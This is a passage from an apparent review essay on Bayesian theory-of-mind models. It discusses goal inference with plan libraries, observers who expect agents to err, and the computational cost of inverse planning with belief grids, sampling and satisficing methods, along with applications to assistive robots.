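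Treger and Kaminka simulated the arm and recorded when each of several recognition programs settled on the correct goal. Three programs that assume a rational agent, including Ramírez and Geffner's from 2010, settled at identical points. These points explained 39% of the variation in people's average response times (R² = 0.39, or a correlation of about 0.63), but only 9% for one of the two goals. Treger and Kaminka then wrote a program that first compares the movement with a plan library of known trajectories and uses rational planning if none fits. It explained 69% of the variation. When they excluded the observed trajectory from the library each time, it explained 80%.

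They concluded that viewers built a plan library during the experiment. After a few trials, viewers knew that this arm often moved in curves, and they hesitated whenever a movement could be the start of more than one familiar curve.

This is good evidence that observers don't always rely on efficiency, but it's weaker evidence against Bayesian theory of mind (BToM). Treger and Kaminka did not test BToM itself. Their program had an advantage in the first comparison because its library contained all the trajectories people saw. They acknowledge that any library-based program would probably have done equally well there. The evidence consists of 14 average response times from a single task. A Bayesian observer could also learn how this arm tends to move, and would then hesitate over the same overlapping curves. The results count mainly against the assumption that observers get P(actions | goal)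 from efficient planning alone.

### Observers who expect mistakes

Another way to relax strict rationality is to let the observer expect the agent to plan badly. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this within Bayesian theory of mind in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. The agent in their model usually plans only a few steps ahead, sometimes carries out an action it didn't intend, and in some tasks temporarily confuses its goal with a similar one. They compared it with the usual softmax model, in which the agent plans perfectly and errs only in its choices.

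In their first experiment, an agent moves through a maze to reach one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and can use each key only once. In one scene it uses a key on the first door to the red gem without first collecting the two more keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second door. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never get there. At the same moment, the softmax model's probability shifted from the red gem towards the yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key, because an agent that plans perfectly would not make its own goal unreachable.

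In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", people inferred "pear", but the softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across 16 scenes in each experiment, the full model's correlations with people's average judgments were 0.87 (18 people) and 0.86 (27 people), higher than any rival model's. But the softmax model did slightly better on stray actions in the maze. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two, which made them look like slips. Alanqary and colleagues tuned every model to the same judgments they used to score it, although the full model kept its lead under most settings.

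The researchers also asked people whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two scenes. When it had, 81% noticed in the maze and 70% in the block task, but people correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. People could evidently infer the right goal without being able to explain what had gone wrong. This fits the model as an account of what people compute, but gives little support to the idea that they consciously work through a list of possible errors.

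An observer who expects limited planning might also choose Nakahashi and Yamada's orange door, since a robot that thinks only a few steps ahead could miss the shorter route. Nakahashi and Yamada explain people's judgments by limits on the observer's own reasoning, while Alanqary and colleagues explain them by the observer's assumption that the agent's planning is limited. The two studies used different tasks, and their results don't show which explanation is right.

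Alanqary and colleagues also assume that the agent and the observer share knowledge of the environment, so their experiments leave out the false beliefs that distinguish the food-truck model. In 2024, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* compared its model with both the goals and the beliefs that people attribute to an agent in a puzzle with doors and keys.

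## Computing the inference efficiently

An observer who considers every combination of belief and desire must do two calculations, one inside the other. For each set of desires the student might have, she must work out how he would act under any belief. She must then compare every combination with the path he took. Both calculations are manageable in the food-truck scenes, but they grow very quickly in larger ones.

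### Planning for every possible student

The student's belief state can divide probability among the arrangements of trucks in any way, and his best action may depend on the division. A program can't plan for infinitely many beliefs, so it might consider only those in which every probability is a multiple of 0.1. If two of the three trucks always fill the two parking spots, there are 6 arrangements. Each belief divides ten tenths among them, which can be done in 15! / (10! × 5!) = 3,003 ways. If the spots can also be empty, there are 13 arrangements and 646,646 beliefs. Adding a fourth truck gives 21 arrangements and about 30 million beliefs.

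A finer grid also takes more computation. With 6 arrangements, steps of 0.01 would give about 97 million beliefs instead of 3,003. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes the same trade-off for an agent with two independent beliefs, each a single probability. Steps of 0.1 give 121 combinations, and steps of 0.01 give 10,201. The paper uses steps of 0.1 and estimates the values in between, so the value at 0.84 comes from the values at 0.8 and 0.9.

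Better algorithms help, but they can't make every problem easy. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that exact planning over belief states is PSPACE-hard when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, so no known method stays fast on the hardest problems. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Practical solvers therefore approximate the answer. Some calculate values for only a sample of the beliefs an agent could reach, while others simulate possible futures.

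The student can reach very few beliefs. Once he has seen the Korean truck, only three possibilities remain for the far spot, and he learns which is true when he sees the spot. But the observer doesn't know which belief he started with, so she has to work out his plan for each of many possible starting beliefs.

### Weighing every combination

In their 2011 model, Baker and colleagues gave each of the three trucks one of seven reward values, from −20 to 100 in steps of 20, which makes 7³ = 343 reward functions. For each function, their program ran point-based value iteration over an evenly spaced grid of beliefs. Value iteration starts with rough values and repeatedly recalculates each one from the values of the situations that could follow, until the values stop changing much. The result covers all the student's possible beliefs, so the program doesn't have to plan again for each starting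 belief.

The starting beliefs also lay on a grid with a resolution of 7. If this means seven levels from 0 to 1, there are 28 ways to divide the probability among the three possibilities for the far spot, and 28 × 343 = 9,604 combinations of belief and desires. A path of 15 steps then requires about 144,000 action probabilities, which is a small computation.

Because the student may overlook a truck, one starting belief can lead to several later ones. Baker and colleagues compare their calculation to the forward-backward algorithm, a standard method for inferring a hidden sequence of states. Their calculation keeps one running total for each belief he might now hold, instead of tracing every possible sequence of trucks noticed and overlooked. A second pass, backward from the end of the path, uses his later steps to revise the probabilities of his earlier beliefs.

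The planning was therefore approximate, but the inference summed over every hypothesis on the grid. Baker and colleagues described the model as an ideal observer with hypothetically unlimited computing power and asked how close people came to it, so speed was not the aim. The 2014 chapter may have used other settings and discussed efficiency differently. The later work described here tests the general idea that approximate inference can make inverse planning practical, rather than a particular claim in the chapter.

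Summing over every hypothesis soon becomes impractical as the number of unknowns increases. Pöppel (2018), in *Incremental Learning of Mental Models for Behavior Understanding*, points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of mental states, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over all their combinations. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) models six beliefs relevant to wildfire evacuation, taken from a behavioural theory. These have 2⁶ = 64 joint configurations, few enough for exact inference, whereas fifteen beliefs would have 32,768. The model still performed well with only four of the six beliefs, but much worse with two, so an observer can apparently ignore some of a person's beliefs if she knows which ones matter.

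### Trying a simple explanation first

The neighbour in the first section probably doesn't consider whether the man at the door has a false belief until he turns round. Before that, she can assume that he has his keys. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) built a program that works this way.

In one study, researchers recorded people navigating mazes of 20 by 13 blocks. In some conditions, the people didn't know which goal was where or how the maze was laid out. A full Bayesian model has to consider beliefs about both, but it can't consider every possible layout, because 260 blocks that could each be open or a wall have 2²⁶⁰ arrangements.

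Pöppel and Kopp's program starts with the simplest model, which infers only the goal and assumes that the person knows everything relevant. After each action a, it adds −log P(a) to a running total of surprise, where P(a) is the probability the model gave that action. An action with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. If the total passes a threshold, the program switches to the model under which the whole path is least surprising. It then raises the threshold by 50% so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth.

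This program outperformed the full model and needed less computation. The full model can explain more kinds of behaviour but has to spread its probability over more explanations, which leaves less for the actions people take. However, the program chose among only three sets of assumptions, and Pöppel and Kopp expect such a simple switching rule to have problems when there are many more. The score measured how well each model predicted people's behaviour, so a model could score well while being wrong about what they believed.

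Nor is the exact calculation always the closest to human judgment, as Nakahashi and Yamada's comparison showed.

### Extending plans as the agent acts

Value iteration does all its planning before the observer sees the first action, including for situations that never arise. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a method from 2020, plans as the actions come in. It is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of weighted hypotheses and updates their weights with each new observation. Each hypothesis includes a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, the program multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that action and extends the plan only as far as needed. Because the plans are partial, the method can follow an agent that fails and turns back.

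*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* uses a variant of this method in a puzzle with doors and keys. A player wants one of four gems and may need keys hidden in two or three boxes. The program lists every combination of goal and box contents. With three boxes, each empty or holding a red or blue key, there are 27 possible arrangements of keys and 4 × 27 = 108 hypotheses. A search program estimates the cost of reaching each gem and reuses its earlier results as the player moves. Since every move has a predictable result and the program lists all the hypotheses, it doesn't need to sample. In a larger puzzle, it could start from a representative sample of hypotheses.

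The researchers showed 18 scenes to 100 people, who each judged nine. The model's correlations with people's judgments were 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs. A simpler model assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the gem it wants, so it could not account for a detour to fetch a key. Its correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04.

These results don't show that the method can handle the food-truck problem efficiently, because the player knows what is in every box. An agent that knows everything can plan without a POMDP, which removes the more demanding of the two calculations. The observer is unsure what the player believes only because she can't see inside the boxes herself. Unlike the student, the player would never go to look in a box and turn back disappointed. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) gives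 the player a separate starting belief, which changes with what the player sees, so the player can be unsure or mistaken.

### Inferring a path from a snapshot

Sometimes the observer sees no actions at all. A photograph of the man on his doorstep doesn't show whether he has just come out or is about to go back in. In 2023 Chandra, Chen and colleagues, in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, developed a faster way to infer an agent's goal from a single snapshot. For each goal g, the observer needs the probability that a snapshot of an agent pursuing it would show state x:

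P(x | g) = Σ_π P(π | g) × 1[x ∈ π] / |π|

Here π is a complete path from a possible starting point to the goal, and P(π | g) is the probability that the agent starts there and takes that path. The term 1[x ∈ π] is 1 if the path passes through x and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the path's length, |π|, assumes that the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any moment of the trip.

An earlier model by Lopez-Brau and colleagues estimated this sum by rejection sampling, which simulates complete trips and discards those that miss x, which is most of them. If one trip in a thousand passes through x, ten simulated trips will all miss it 99% of the time, leaving nothing to base an estimate on. The earlier model's answers were close to people's, but it needed more than 300,000 samples per goal on a 7-by-7 grid with two entrances.

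Chandra and colleagues simulate only trips that pass through x. Their program samples one path forwards from x to the goal and another backwards from x to a possible starting point. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most light from a lamp never reaches it.

Tracing backwards at random would produce many absurd trips, so the program is more likely to choose earlier states from which a sensible agent would have moved to the current one. It then reweights each path to correct for this. At each backward step it might stop with probability 0.1 and divide the weight of any path that continues by 0.9, which keeps the estimate correct on average. If the possible starting points are rare, the program can simulate some trips forwards from them and join the backward path to one of these.

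The program plans with A* search, which looks for the best route between two particular states. It therefore plans only for states that come up, so extra rooms that nobody would visit don't add computation.

Ten samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than before, gave results of comparable quality on the small grid. Each new sample takes more work than a simple simulated trip, so the saving in running time there was probably smaller. In a task where the agent was spelling a word with blocks, even 1,000 attempts at rejection sampling sometimes produced no usable sample. Chandra and colleagues also collected judgments from 200 people and found strong correlations with the model's predictions, including in a maze with doors and keys.

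Chandra and colleagues describe the number of samples as plausible for human cognition. They also doubt that people calculate values for every state in advance, since people can judge new scenes quickly. Their method is a better candidate for how people think than planning for 343 reward functions. But as with the food-truck ratings, a close match to people's judgments doesn't establish which procedure they use. The evidence that people draw a few samples would be stronger if their answers varied between occasions as much as small samples do, or if they responded more slowly to scenes that required more samples.

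The main tasks also involve an agent that knows its surroundings. Chandra and colleagues include an example with partial observability, but the measured speed-up is for inferring goals, not for inferring beliefs and desires together.

### Using language models as translators

*Grounding Language about Belief* uses a language model only to translate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" into logical formulas, after showing it a few example translations. The inverse planner has already assigned a probability to each hypothesis about the player. The program adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses in which the formula is true.

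Dividing the work this way lets people ask about beliefs in ordinary English, including sentences with "not", "and" and "or". It doesn't reduce the computation the inference requires, because the planner still has to evaluate every goal and every possible set of box contents.

The answer also depends on the prior. In the example with 27 possible box contents, "there is a red key in box 1" is true in 9 cases, while "there is a key in box 2 or box 3" is true in 24. If every case is equally probable at the start, the first statement has a probability of 1/3 and the second 8/9 before the player moves. The model matched people's belief ratings better when each statement started at 0.5, with a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.86. People seem to have judged how far the player's actions supported a statement, without counting the ways it could be true.

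A language model could also generate the candidate goals and beliefs, which would reduce the computation more directly. But it might leave out the right explanation. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses it is given, so the program could then be very confident in a wrong explanation because it fits better than the others.

### Machines that help people

An assistant has to infer what someone wants while there is still time to help. In 2015, Zhao, Holtzen and colleagues cited Baker and Tenenbaum's 2014 chapter in *Represent and Infer Human Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, which proposed robots that infer people's intentions and beliefs from video. For example, a robot that inferred that someone wanted to move a heavy object could pull from the other side.

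Their robot would start with a network of tasks that breaks down a goal such as drinking water into walking to a mug, picking it up and filling it at a dispenser. A motion planner would predict how someone carrying out each plan would move, and the program would compare these predictions with the video. The network makes the search easier, but somebody has to supply it in advance, as with a plan library.

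Zhao and colleagues warned that efficient inference would matter because the number of possible explanations grows quickly, especially when someone pursues several plans at once. Two plans of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways, and three such plans in 756,756. They proposed a design but reported no test results, and they described inferring interleaved plans as an unstudied problem.

In 2017, Baker and colleagues wrote that their work could help engineers build machines that interact with people more fluently, but their experiments tested only how well the model matched human judgments. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream way to model uncertainty in its field.

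A helper may not need the full posterior. Pöppel argues that a system can be unsure or wrong about some of a person's mental states, as long as it chooses suitable actions. For example, an assistant can bring a man the keys he is looking for without knowing whether he thought they were in his coat or in the car. In other cases, a person needs help because of a mistaken belief. Pöppel proposed testing this with a game in which a person heads for a goal without knowing that the way is blocked. To clear the path in time, the system would have to infer both the goal and the mistaken belief.
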